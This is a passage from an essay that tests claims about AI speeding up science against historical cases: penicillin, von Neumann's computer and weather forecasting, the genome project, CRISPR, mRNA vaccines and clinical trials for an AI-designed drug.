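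Sampat reports that the yield in the United States rose from 4 units of penicillin per millilitre in 1941 to 900 in 1944. In March 1942, treating a single patient used half the country's supply. The table shows how output grew once the plants opened. The last column is based on two million units per patient, the amount Mailer and Mason say a single infection could require.

| Year | American output (billions of units) | Patients this could treat |
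|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | about 10,000 |
| 1944 | 1,633 to 1,663 | more than 800,000 |
| 1945 | 6,800 to 7,952 | 3.4 to 4 million |

The ranges cover the figures from the American Chemical Society, Mailer and Mason, and HistoryNet. For 1943, Mailer and Mason give 231 billion units, which is probably a misprint. Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949.

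### What more genius would have changed

More chemists of the same kind would probably not have produced synthetic penicillin in time for the war. The chemists lacked reactions that Sheehan took years to invent, and they did not know the structure for certain until 1945. Better judgement might have led them to trust the structure Abraham and Chain proposed in 1943, but they would still have had to invent a way to build the ring. Even after Sheehan succeeded, companies continued to make penicillin by growing mould in tanks, as they do today.

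The wartime failure is weaker evidence against the argument about AI than it first appears. The American programme ended within a year of Hodgkin working out penicillin's structure, partly because fermentation had made synthesis unnecessary. Sheehan later synthesised penicillin with a small group, so the problem was solvable. Chemical reactions usually take hours or days. A very large number of researchers with enough laboratories could have tried many more of them than Sheehan's group did, and might well have succeeded in much less than the nine years his group took.

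Better forecasting could have helped the fermentation effort sooner, because good evidence that synthesis was years away would have removed the fear of some people in the industry that it would make fermentation plants worthless. Moving the chemists to fermentation would have achieved less, because most of them had no experience of growing moulds, and Pfizer was already building its big tank by the time the government drew up the synthesis contracts.

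Companies and officials also wanted proof that penicillin worked in patients, but there was too little of it to test quickly. At the end of 1942 the United States had enough for about 100 patients. The Army began its own tests in the spring of 1943 and only then came to regard the drug as vital. The government could have ordered large tanks in December 1941, when the results from Peoria convinced the head of Merck that industry could produce penicillin, but that would have meant risking a lot of money on results from a handful of patients. Had it done so, the plants might have opened about a year earlier, though at first with a weaker strain than the one from the melon.

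The most time could have been saved in the years before the war. Fifteen and a half years passed between Fleming's observation and the opening of Pfizer's plant, and for about ten of them hardly anyone was working on penicillin as a medicine. Without those ten years the project would have gone almost three times as fast. The true saving would have been smaller, because fermentation chemists were learning during those years how to grow moulds in tanks. In 1929 Pfizer was only beginning to grow them below the surface, in small flasks. Penicillin in the early 1930s would have saved many lives but would probably have stayed scarce and expensive for years.

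The work on synthesis became useful after the war. While trying to synthesize penicillin, Sheehan's group made 6-APA, the core of the molecule without its side chain. In 1957 scientists at the British company Beecham, working with Chain, found a way to extract the same compound from fermentation broth. Chemists could attach different side chains to it to make penicillins that the mould does not produce, including ampicillin and amoxicillin. According to Sampat, Beecham used several of Sheehan's methods to do this and relied on Sheehan's sponsor, Bristol Laboratories, for help with manufacturing. Some of the new drugs worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the original penicillin, and patients could swallow them instead of injecting them.

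## Von Neumann's computer and the first weather forecasts by machine

Von Neumann was only a part-time consultant on the hydrogen bomb. The engineering project he led himself was to build a computer, which he began at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in late 1945. He wanted it for science, especially weather forecasting. It took about six years instead of the expected three, mainly because nobody could supply a working memory. Weather forecasters have since been able to do far more calculation almost every year, so the record of their forecasts shows how much a science gains from more calculation.

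### Six years instead of three

In June 1945 von Neumann wrote a report on a planned computer called EDVAC, which would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers. Users could then change the program without rewiring the machine, which took a day or two on ENIAC. Only his name was on the report, which angered J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had designed ENIAC and worked out many of the new ideas with him.

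The Institute had no laboratory equipment, and most of its professors were sceptical. *On John von Neumann and His Role* (Aspray, 2005) explains that, to win over the trustees, von Neumann listed ten scientific problems the computer would solve and threatened to leave for another university. The Army and Navy agreed to pay for the work in return for detailed progress reports. Other laboratories could use the reports to build computers for military jobs, which left von Neumann's computer free for research.

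| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Time | about 3 years | about 6 years |
| Cost | about $300,000 | about $650,000, as projected in 1950 |
| Memory | about 4,000 numbers | 1,024 numbers |

Von Neumann and two colleagues, Herman Goldstine and Arthur Burks, finished the logical design in June 1946, after months of work on the part of the job that suited von Neumann best. *A Description of the Electronic Computer at the Institute for Advanced Studies* (Estrin, 1952) reports that about five engineers then needed almost six years to build the machine. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office* dates the computer's first calculations to the summer of 1951 and its completion to January 1952.

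Hiring caused the first delay. Von Neumann tried and failed to recruit Eckert, the most experienced computer engineer in the country. The engineering team did not assemble until the summer of 1946, as one of its members recalled in Stern's *An Interview with Willis H. Ware* (1981). The first arrivals had to set up beside the men's lavatory in the basement, according to Dyson's *Off-the-Shelf Parts, Off-the-Wall Ideas*.

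The memory caused most of the delay. The design relied on the Selectron, a new vacuum tube that the electronics company RCA was developing nearby. Each tube was supposed to store 4,096 bits. According to the University of Manchester's history of early computing, RCA planned to make 200 by the end of 1946 but had none available in the spring of 1948. RCA also had to cut each tube's capacity to 256 bits. Meanwhile it had moved resources to colour television, according to The RCA Selectron's *The people of the Institute for Advanced Study*.

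Rochester, an IBM engineer, visited in February 1949, when the computer should have been finished. In *The IAS Computer*, Rochester (1949) wrote that the input and output equipment worked and the arithmetic circuits were nearly done, but there was no memory. He wrote that RCA still thought the Selectrons were "just around the corner". The Princeton engineers had begun work on an alternative, the Williams tube, which stored bits as spots of electric charge on a screen like a television's. British engineers at Manchester had first used it in a computer in 1948. Estrin says the Princeton team first connected its memory to the arithmetic unit in about 1950.

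Even then the computer was awkward to use. *An early history of computing at Princeton* (Edwards, 2012) reports that filling the memory took about eight minutes and printing its contents, which the engineers had to do whenever they were looking for a fault, took sixteen. In 1952 they adapted an IBM card punch to do both jobs in seconds.

More people like von Neumann would probably not have made the memory work sooner. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer, said in Invention & Technology's *How Von Neumann Showed The Way* that von Neumann often had "only the foggiest ideas" about how to build something. More engineers like Bigelow might have helped a great deal, because five people could not develop several kinds of memory at once. In May 1949 a group at Cambridge University, following the EDVAC report, completed a computer with a simpler kind of memory, which stored numbers as pulses of sound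 in tubes of mercury. This memory was much slower, but the Cambridge computer was running two years before the one in Princeton.

### Copies that ran before the original

Von Neumann did not patent the design, and he gave other groups reports, circuits, photographs and advice. Deane (2003), in *The IAS Computer Family Scrapbook*, counts 18 hand-built and 29 factory-made computers based on the design, in countries including Sweden, Israel, Australia and Japan.

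Some of these machines ran before the one in Princeton was finished. The University of Illinois began building ORDVAC for the Army in 1949 and completed it in November 1951, for $250,000. Los Alamos had its version, MANIAC, running in March 1952. Deane also counts MANIAC as earlier than the original, because he dates the original's completion to June 1952, when the Institute dedicated it. A Minnesota company had used von Neumann's logical designs in a codebreaking computer for the Navy that was working by the end of 1950.

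ORDVAC took less than three years to build, compared with six for the Institute's machine, and cost less than half as much. This is a bigger saving than the Soviet Union got from the stolen bomb design, probably because the Illinois engineers could buy most of their parts and ask the designers for help. They also started when the memory problem was nearly solved. AI copies could share what they learned even more freely than von Neumann did, which would help every project after the first, but the first group would still have to wait for working memory hardware.

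### A forecast that needed better equations

The idea of calculating the weather was much older than the computer. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described the first serious attempt in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). He divided the atmosphere into boxes and used the laws of physics to calculate how the air in each would change. As a test, he spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour change in the weather over central Europe on a day in 1910. He calculated that the air pressure would rise by 145 millibars, but it had hardly changed. A rise that large is roughly the difference between normal pressure and the pressure at the centre of the strongest typhoon on record.

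Richardson estimated that 64,000 people calculating together could keep up with the world's weather, but their forecasts would have been bad. In his own calculation, small errors in the wind measurements had created huge, fast-moving waves that the real atmosphere did not contain. Peter Lynch showed in *The Emergence of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2006) that Richardson's method gives a sensible answer once the starting data have been smoothed to remove these waves. Richardson's time steps were also too long. In 1928 the mathematicians Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy proved that such calculations go wrong if a wave can cross more than about one grid box in a single step.

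Jule Charney, who joined von Neumann's weather group in 1948, found a way round both problems. He simplified the equations so that they left out the fast waves and kept the slow movements that make up the weather. The group began with the simplest version, which treats the atmosphere as a single layer:

D(ζ + f)/Dt = 0

Here ζ (zeta) is the spin of the air relative to the ground, f is the spin it has because the Earth rotates, and D/Dt means the rate of change for a piece of air as it moves. Under the equation, the total spin, ζ + f, stays the same. Air moving north gains spin from the Earth's rotation, so it must lose some of its spin relative to the ground. To make a forecast, the group calculated where the wind would carry the spin over the next hour or so, worked out the new winds from the result, and repeated this until the forecast reached 24 hours.

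The equations were ready before the Princeton computer was, so the group borrowed ENIAC, which the Army had moved to Maryland. For 33 days and nights in March and April 1950, the group ran forecasts for North America and the surrounding oceans on a grid of 270 points. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (1950), by Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and von Neumann, describes four 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute. Much of that time was spent sorting and feeding in punched cards, which faster electronics would not have sped up. In 2008 Peter and Owen Lynch ran the same calculation on a mobile phone in less than a second.

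The forecasts got some of the large-scale movements right and missed others. A model with a single layer of atmosphere can't show how a new storm forms, because storms draw energy from temperature differences that vary with height. The group therefore used the Princeton computer to run models with several layers, and tested them on a violent storm that had struck the eastern United States in November 1950. Edwards says the run took more than 800,000 multiplications. The model reproduced the storm's development, but its designers already knew what had happened.

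Routine computer forecasts began in Sweden in 1954, on the BESK, and in the United States in 1955, on the IBM 701. Both computers were descendants of von Neumann's machine. Aspray calls the Princeton model a great success and says it became the basis of the American weather service's forecasts. But Frederick Shuman, who worked on the computer forecasts and later wrote a history of the programme, says they could not at first compete with forecasts drawn by hand. The forecasters went back to a single-layer model and had useful forecasts by about 1958.

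The weather forecasts support the argument about AI more than the computer itself does. Calculation was scarce in 1950, and computers made a new kind of forecasting possible within a few years. But the calculation was useful only because Charney had chosen better equations.

### A day per decade

Since about 1980, the range of useful forecasts has grown by roughly one day per decade. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that a six-day forecast was by then as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. The best forecasts of large-scale weather are now useful up to about ten days ahead.

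The largest forecasting computers do at least a trillion times as many operations a second as ENIAC. If the useful range of forecasts grew from one day to ten over the same period, each tenfold increase in computing power came with about 18 extra hours of forecast on average. Computing accounts for only part of that gain, because observations and methods improved too.

Forecasters can partly separate these causes by applying one forecasting system to observations from many years. Dick Dee and colleagues did this in *The ERA-Interim reanalysis* (2011), applying a 2006 system to observations going back to 1979. In the northern hemisphere, the 2006 system's forecasts for the early 1980s were much better than those issued at the time, and its forecasts improved only slowly for later years. So most of the northern gain came from better models and better use of the data, not from more data. In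 the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, the forecasts improved much more as satellites supplied new observations.

Separating ideas from computing power is harder, because the 2006 system would have been useless on a computer from 1980. One of the most important ideas, called 4D-Var, adjusts the starting state of a model until its predictions fit all the observations made over several hours. Researchers worked it out in the 1980s, but the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the leading forecasting centre, did not have enough computing power to run it every day until 1997. A million extra scientists in 1985 might have found ways to do this with less computation, but they could not have had the satellite measurements of the next twenty years.

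### Why forecasts run out

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from a printout, and typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then became completely different. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz showed that even three simple equations can behave this way, behavior that scientists now call chaos.

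If errors double every d days, a forecast stays useful for

T = d × log₂(E/e)

where e is the error in the starting measurements and E is the error at which the forecast becomes worthless. Halving the starting error adds only d days. If d is two, measurements ten times as accurate add almost seven days, and the next tenfold improvement adds the same again. There would still be no final limit, because sufficiently accurate measurements could extend the forecast as far as anyone liked.

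Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is worse than this, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster than errors in large ones. According to the standard theory of turbulence, each time observers measure features half as big, they gain only about 63% as much forecast time as they did from the previous halving. If the first halving adds a day, an infinite number of further halvings would add only 1.7 more. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues tested this with modern models in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They found that making starting errors ten times smaller would extend forecasts by up to five days, and put the limit at about two weeks.

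This limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can sometimes predict months ahead that a season will be warmer or wetter than usual, because slow changes in the ocean affect the average. But if Lorenz was right, no amount of intelligence would let anyone predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon two months away. Amodei had this kind of case in mind when he listed chaotic systems among the limits on AI.

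Von Neumann hoped to control the weather as well as predict it. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled him saying that computers would predict the stable processes in the atmosphere, while people would control the unstable ones with small, well-placed disturbances. In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he expected deliberate intervention in the climate within a few decades, for example by spreading dark material on ice to melt it. He feared that countries would use such methods against one another.

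Seventy years later, nobody can steer the weather. From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds with silver iodide, but never showed that the seeding worked. Seeding can produce some extra snow from suitable clouds, but that is far from what von Neumann imagined. His plan had a basic flaw, because choosing the right small disturbance requires predicting what the atmosphere would do with and without it, and chaos makes that impossible more than a short time ahead. He was closer to the truth about climate, suggesting in the same essay that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world.

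### AI weather models

Since 2022, AI models have changed how forecasters do the calculation. Conventional models solve physical equations for every box in a grid, while an AI model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, usually six or twelve hours later, and repeats that step. Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced one called GraphCast in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023). It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip and was more accurate than the European Centre's main physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures.

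The European Centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. It reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025. It said its set of AI forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than its conventional set, though its main AI model was worse at predicting hurricane strength.

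At a rate of one day per decade, a gain of 18 to 24 hours equals seven to ten years of progress, and it came within about four years of the first competitive AI models. Some of this gain was catching up, because the American physical forecasts had long been less accurate than the European ones. Even so, small teams used AI to speed up a science.

They could do it because the data already existed. GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5, an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the whole atmosphere that the European Centre makes by combining old observations with a physical model. The AI models that forecasting centres use also start each forecast from a conventional analysis of the latest observations. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025), by Anna Allen and colleagues, presents Aardvark, a model that skips this analysis and turns observations directly into forecasts. Aardvark beat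 the American physical model on several measures, but it too learned from ERA5.

An AI model can also fail when the weather is unlike anything in its data. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all the strong hurricanes from a model's training data, and the model then could not predict the strongest ones. When they removed strong hurricanes from only one ocean, the model could still predict them there from what it had learned elsewhere. If nobody had recorded those hurricanes, more computing could not have supplied the missing examples.

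Researchers disagree about whether AI models can get past the two-week limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends, so a forecast that looks stable in such a model may not be stable in the real atmosphere. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got a more hopeful result by adjusting GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% and kept the forecasts useful for more than 30 days.

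Forecasters can't do this, because the method uses weather that has not happened yet. Some of the adjustments only corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%. That smaller improvement still suggests that current estimates of the atmosphere's state contain errors that better analysis could remove. A useful 30-day forecast would require finding those errors from observations made before the forecast begins.

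## The human genome, CRISPR and Covid-19 vaccines

Small teams could build AI weather models quickly because forecasters had spent decades collecting the data. Biologists often have to produce their data first, by reading DNA, growing cells or treating patients. Even so, supporters of the "millions of von Neumanns" argument take some of their best examples from biology. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of clever people removing bottlenecks. Amodei counts genome sequencing, CRISPR and the mRNA vaccines used against Covid-19 among the rare discoveries that drive most progress in biology.

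### Reading the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA in order. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, and that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They add that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment.

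Official records support the dates. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran the American side of the project with the Department of Energy, announced its completion in April 2003. The institute's statement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), reports that the project finished two and a half years ahead of schedule and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The saving is less certain, because a later NHGRI fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, reports that precise accounting was difficult with so many countries paying and that most people put the true cost close to the original $3 billion.

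Most of the reading was done before the project's final two years, contrary to the claim. In June 2000, almost three years before the end, the project had a draft covering 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome. The draft had about 150,000 gaps, and only 28% of it met the final standard. Researchers spent the remaining time improving it, leaving fewer than 400 gaps. Reading was fastest just before the draft. In September 1998, public databases held 180 million letters of human DNA, about 6% of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998). The draft was ready 21 months later.

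Better machines probably contributed most to this burst. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Research* explains that the technology of 1990 could have done the job, but far too slowly and expensively. The project therefore spent much of its early years trying to make sequencing 10 to 20 times as efficient. As of 1998, large-scale work on human DNA had only recently become affordable. Around that time, laboratories began to install machines that ran DNA through thin glass tubes instead of slabs of gel. The new machines needed much less attention from technicians.

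Computing mattered because each machine read only a few hundred letters at a time, and somebody had to work out how the fragments fitted together. In 2000 James Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, took about a month to write the program that assembled the public draft. One gifted person clearly removed a bottleneck, but his program would have been useless before the machines had produced the fragments.

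The project also gained a rival in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years. It would break up the whole genome at once and reassemble it by computer, skipping the slow step of mapping large pieces first. Within days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding for the public project. The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* reports that in 1999 the public project moved the target for its draft from December 2001 to spring 2000, and credits both better technology and private competition. Celera's effect on the final date is less clear. Four months after Venter's announcement, NHGRI presented its plan to finish in 2003, but the planning had taken a year and a half, so it must have started before the announcement.

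Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. Money and competition put more machines to work sooner, but they would have achieved little with the machines of 1990. The project ran 1.2 times as fast as planned, but the plan already relied on big improvements in technology, so this figure understates what the engineers did. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that people saw the main bottleneck and worked on it. That work took about eight years, and much of it was building and testing equipment.

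The 2003 sequence also left out about 8% of the genome. NHGRI counted a sequence as finished if the only gaps left were in regions that the technology at the time could not read reliably. Many of these regions consist of long repeats. If a repeat is longer than the fragments a machine can read, many arrangements fit the same fragments, and reasoning alone cannot determine which is right. Researchers needed machines that read much longer fragments. On 31 March 2022, more than 31 years after the fifteen-year project began, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium announced a gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y.

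### CRISPR and the missing 25 years

Amodei sees three signs that a shortage of talent is holding back the biggest discoveries in biology: the same few people often make them, many could have come years earlier, and the successful projects are often small and seemed promising to few people. CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

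A bacterium with a CRISPR system keeps snippets of DNA from viruses that have attacked it, stored between repeated sequences in its own DNA. It copies each snippet into RNA, a related molecule. The RNA guides a protein, called Cas9 in the simplest systems, to any matching DNA, which the protein then cuts. Biologists can cut almost any gene they choose by supplying a different guide. The cell then repairs the cut, and biologists use that repair to disable the gene or replace part of it.

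Nobody knew any of this in the 1980s. Eric Lander (2016), in *The Heroes of CRISPR*, pieced the history together from papers, interviews and journals' rejection letters. Tracy Vence, in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed*, reported that Lander's institute was in a patent dispute over CRISPR at the time, which Lander's article did not disclose. The dispute is a reason to be careful about how Lander assigns credit, but the publication dates are on record.

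| Date | Step | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese team reports odd repeats in the DNA of *E. coli* | Similar repeats to compare them with |
| 1993–2000 | Francisco Mojica finds such repeats in 20 microbes | DNA sequences from more microbes |
| August 2003 | Mojica matches the snippets to viruses | Enough virus sequences in the databases |
| 2007 | A team at a food company proves that the snippets give immunity | The idea that CRISPR was an immune system |
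| 2008 | Two teams reprogram the system and show that it attacks DNA | Proof of immunity |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel find a second essential RNA | Machines that read all the RNA in a microbe |
| June 2012 | Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna cut chosen DNA in a test tube | A full list of the parts |
| January 2013 | Feng Zhang and George Church publish editing in human cells | Versions of the parts that work in human cells |

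Missing data explains much of the sixteen years before 2003. No one had a complete genome of any bacterium until 1995. Mojica, a microbiologist at the University of Alicante, had hardly any money for laboratory work, so he searched databases instead. He had looked for matches to the snippets before and found none, but the databases kept growing. In August 2003 he spent about a week pasting 4,500 snippets into a search program one by one. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, and two-thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA. An AI copy could have repeated the search every day and might have found the first match a year or two sooner, but it could not have matched a snippet to a virus that nobody had sequenced.

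The next delay, in publication, was wasted time. Four journals rejected Mojica's paper, two of them without sending it to reviewers, and it appeared only in February 2005. Two French groups that had reached similar conclusions also had their papers rejected before publishing that year.

Once CRISPR's function was public, people quickly saw how it could be used. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer, in Chicago, showed that CRISPR attacks DNA and predicted in print that it could edit genes in other organisms. They applied for a patent but abandoned the application for lack of experiments. This was 21 years after CRISPR's discovery, not the 25 that Amodei gives, and only three years after anyone had published what CRISPR was for. The delay after 2008 arose because researchers did not know the parts of the CRISPR system. Charpentier, for instance, had used software to spot a promising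 stretch of DNA near the CRISPR genes, but she could not follow it up until she met Vogel, who had begun using new machines to catalogue all of a microbe's RNA.

Getting CRISPR to work in human cells also took repeated experiments. Zhang first heard of CRISPR at a talk in February 2011 and saw a weak effect in human cells by April. He then spent about a year trying other versions of the protein and the RNA. As late as September 2012, experts still doubted that the method would work in human cells.

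Nine years and five months passed between Mojica's search and the papers on human cells. Bacteria grow overnight and human cells in days, so a large group of excellent researchers working on every step at once might have needed only three or four years. If they had also found the match a year or two earlier, they might have saved six to eight of the 25 years in total, making the whole path 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. This is a guess, but judging by the dates, a much bigger saving would probably have required somebody to sequence many more microbes and viruses in the 1990s.

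Amodei's other two signs fit CRISPR unevenly. Zhang did make big discoveries repeatedly, since he had earlier helped develop optogenetics, a way of switching on brain cells with light, which is also on Amodei's list. But Lander credits a dozen or so scientists in nine countries, many of them near the start of their careers. Several groups also reached the same step at almost the same time. Virginijus Siksnys in Lithuania submitted a paper on cutting chosen DNA two months before Charpentier and Doudna did, but the first journal he tried rejected it within six days. This suggests that once the necessary facts were available, the field already had enough people who could take the next step.

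The projects were small. One group belonged to a maker of cultures for yogurt and cheese, and another funded its work with part of a grant for different research. But Lander, quoted by WBUR (2016), points out that the repeats, their function and the second RNA were all discovered through open-ended searches of large sets of genetic data, many of them public. Producing those data cost far more than Mojica's searches did.

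Turning the method into a treatment took even longer than the scientific work after 2003. Britain approved Casgevy, a CRISPR therapy for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, in November 2023, nearly eleven years after the papers on human cells. A trial treated its first patient about six years after those papers, and approval took almost five more years.

### Two days to design a vaccine

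The American company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days. The vaccine contains mRNA with instructions for a patient's cells to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to attack. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, gave Congress most of the dates in the table (*Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge*, 2021). The count runs from when Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence to when the American regulator, the FDA, authorised the vaccine.

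| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch | 13 January–7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Checking and shipping it, and preparing the trial | 7 February–16 March | 38 | 11% |
| Early trials in people | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial, up to the main efficacy result | 27 July–30 November | 126 | 37% |
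| FDA decision | 30 November–18 December | 18 | 5% |
| Total | | 342 | |

Designing Moderna's vaccine instantly would have made it available two days sooner. Trials in people took three-quarters of the total time, even though Moderna started the large trial before the middle one had finished.

Design was so quick because scientists had done most of the thinking years earlier. Moderna had worked on mRNA since 2010 and on coronavirus vaccines since 2015. It had raised more than $5 billion, developed tiny fat particles to carry the mRNA into cells, and made over 100 batches for human trials in the two years before the pandemic. It also knew that the spike protein was a good target, and government scientists had learned from a related virus how to hold the protein in the right shape. Counting from 2010, the vaccine took almost eleven years. More and better researchers would have helped most before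 the pandemic. Amodei similarly says that a lack of support from other scientists delayed mRNA vaccines for years.

Spending money early also saved time. Companies usually build production lines after a drug has been shown to work. Moderna announced a manufacturing deal with the Swiss company Lonza on 1 May, according to Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020), more than two weeks before it reported its first antibody results. By July, the American government had also committed up to $955 million to the vaccine's development. Much of this spending would have been wasted if the vaccine had failed, but it worked, and Moderna delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of the year. If the company had waited until after authorisation to sign the deal, and then taken just as long to get ready, the first large deliveries would have come in the summer of 2021.

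By February 2021, filling vials was one of the bottlenecks in production, so Moderna proposed putting up to 15 doses in each vial, which would finish production runs sooner and use fewer scarce supplies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of cheap, clever fix from AI. The change raised output but did not shorten the trials.

Amodei writes that mRNA vaccines won approval in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. For Moderna, nine months is the time from the first human dose to authorisation. Two months after that dose, in mid-May 2020, the company was about to report antibodies in eight people. This was encouraging but did not prove that the vaccine prevented disease. An mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac also produced antibodies in early trials, but its large trial later found that it prevented only about half of cases.

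Proving that a vaccine protects people takes longer. Moderna's volunteers had two injections four weeks apart, and the large trial counted cases from two weeks after the second. A two-month schedule would have left less than three weeks for counting, but the actual trial took four months to reach 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. Researchers could have got an answer sooner by deliberately infecting young, healthy volunteers, but they would have had to accept the ethical risk, skip the usual early trials and give up most of the safety follow-up. Even then, the dosing schedule meant the trial would have needed close to two months. A government could have chosen to run such a trial, but greater intelligence would not have made that decision easy.

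Even at eleven months, Moderna's vaccine was one of the fastest ever developed. The FDA had authorised a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech a week earlier. Before the pandemic, the record was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s. The process was more than four times as fast this time because the technology was already prepared, money was almost unlimited and trial volunteers caught the disease quickly.

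### Trials as the main bottleneck

Ordinary drugs have none of those advantages. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about trial policy, estimates in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Teslo expects trials and regulation to hold medicine back more than ever as AI speeds up the research that comes before them.

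Teslo's broadest evidence is that the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen since 1960, although scientific tools have improved enormously. This is called Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the reverse of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. If better science were enough, she argues, the number should have risen. The decline has eased in the past decade, partly because genetics now helps companies pick better targets and partly because they have moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

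Eroom's law is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Companies have already found many of the easier drugs, and a new drug has to improve on existing ones. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so companies pay for many failures for each success. If AI raised the success rate from, say, one in ten to five in ten, the same spending on trials would produce five times as many drugs, though each would still take seven years. The help from genetics suggests that choosing better candidates does raise the rate of discovery. Teslo's argument is stronger about the time each project takes, which better choices shorten much less.

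She also gives cases in which the science worked but cost was still an obstacle. Adaptimmune, a company with two therapies for rare cancers, is struggling to stay in business because developing them cost so much. Doctors saved an infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for that child alone, but scientists can't easily do the same for other children because manufacturing costs too much, partly because of regulation. As evidence that faster trials help, Teslo cites China, whose companies' share of large Western drug companies' licensing deals rose from zero to more than half in a decade. China's scientific workforce and research spending also grew in those years, so faster trials can't explain the whole increase.

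When Teslo raised these obstacles with an employee of an AI company, he replied that AI would soon be extremely persuasive, presumably meaning that it could talk people into changing the rules. She had already cited housing, which has grown more expensive even though builders have known for decades how to build it better. Persuasion might speed up reform, but rules don't account for all of a trial's length, as the schedule of a recent AI-designed drug shows.

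### An AI-designed drug in the speed of traffic

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's AI systems picked the protein to target at the end of 2019 and then designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules per project and take an average of 12 to 18 months to get a drug candidate ready for safety testing, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. After that, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Allison Proffitt, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

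A 12-week trial in 71 patients gave promising results. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose taken at once, and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Insilico published this in 2025 and dosed the first patient in the final trial, known as Phase 3, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The schedule that Insilico gave in July has approval in September 2030, which divides the four years as follows:

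- Recruiting 320 patients takes 26 months.
- The last patient then takes the drug or a placebo for 12 months.
- Analysing the results and preparing the application take about 4 months.
- The regulator's review takes 6 months.

On this schedule, rentosertib will have taken almost eleven years from target to approval. AI saved between one and three years at the start, making the whole project about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without it. Doing the design work instantly would save at most another year and a half.

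Enrolling patients is the longest part of the final trial. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals, each enrolling roughly one patient every four months. With ten times as many hospitals recruiting at the same rate, the company could finish enrolment in under three months and cut the four years almost in half. AI copies could help find suitable patients and handle the paperwork, but somebody would have to pay the hospitals, and enough patients would have to agree. The copies could not shorten the year of treatment, which Insilico needs because the disease progresses slowly.

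Amodei replies to objections like Teslo's that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so researchers need huge trials to measure the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. The standard formula for the size of a trial supports him:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

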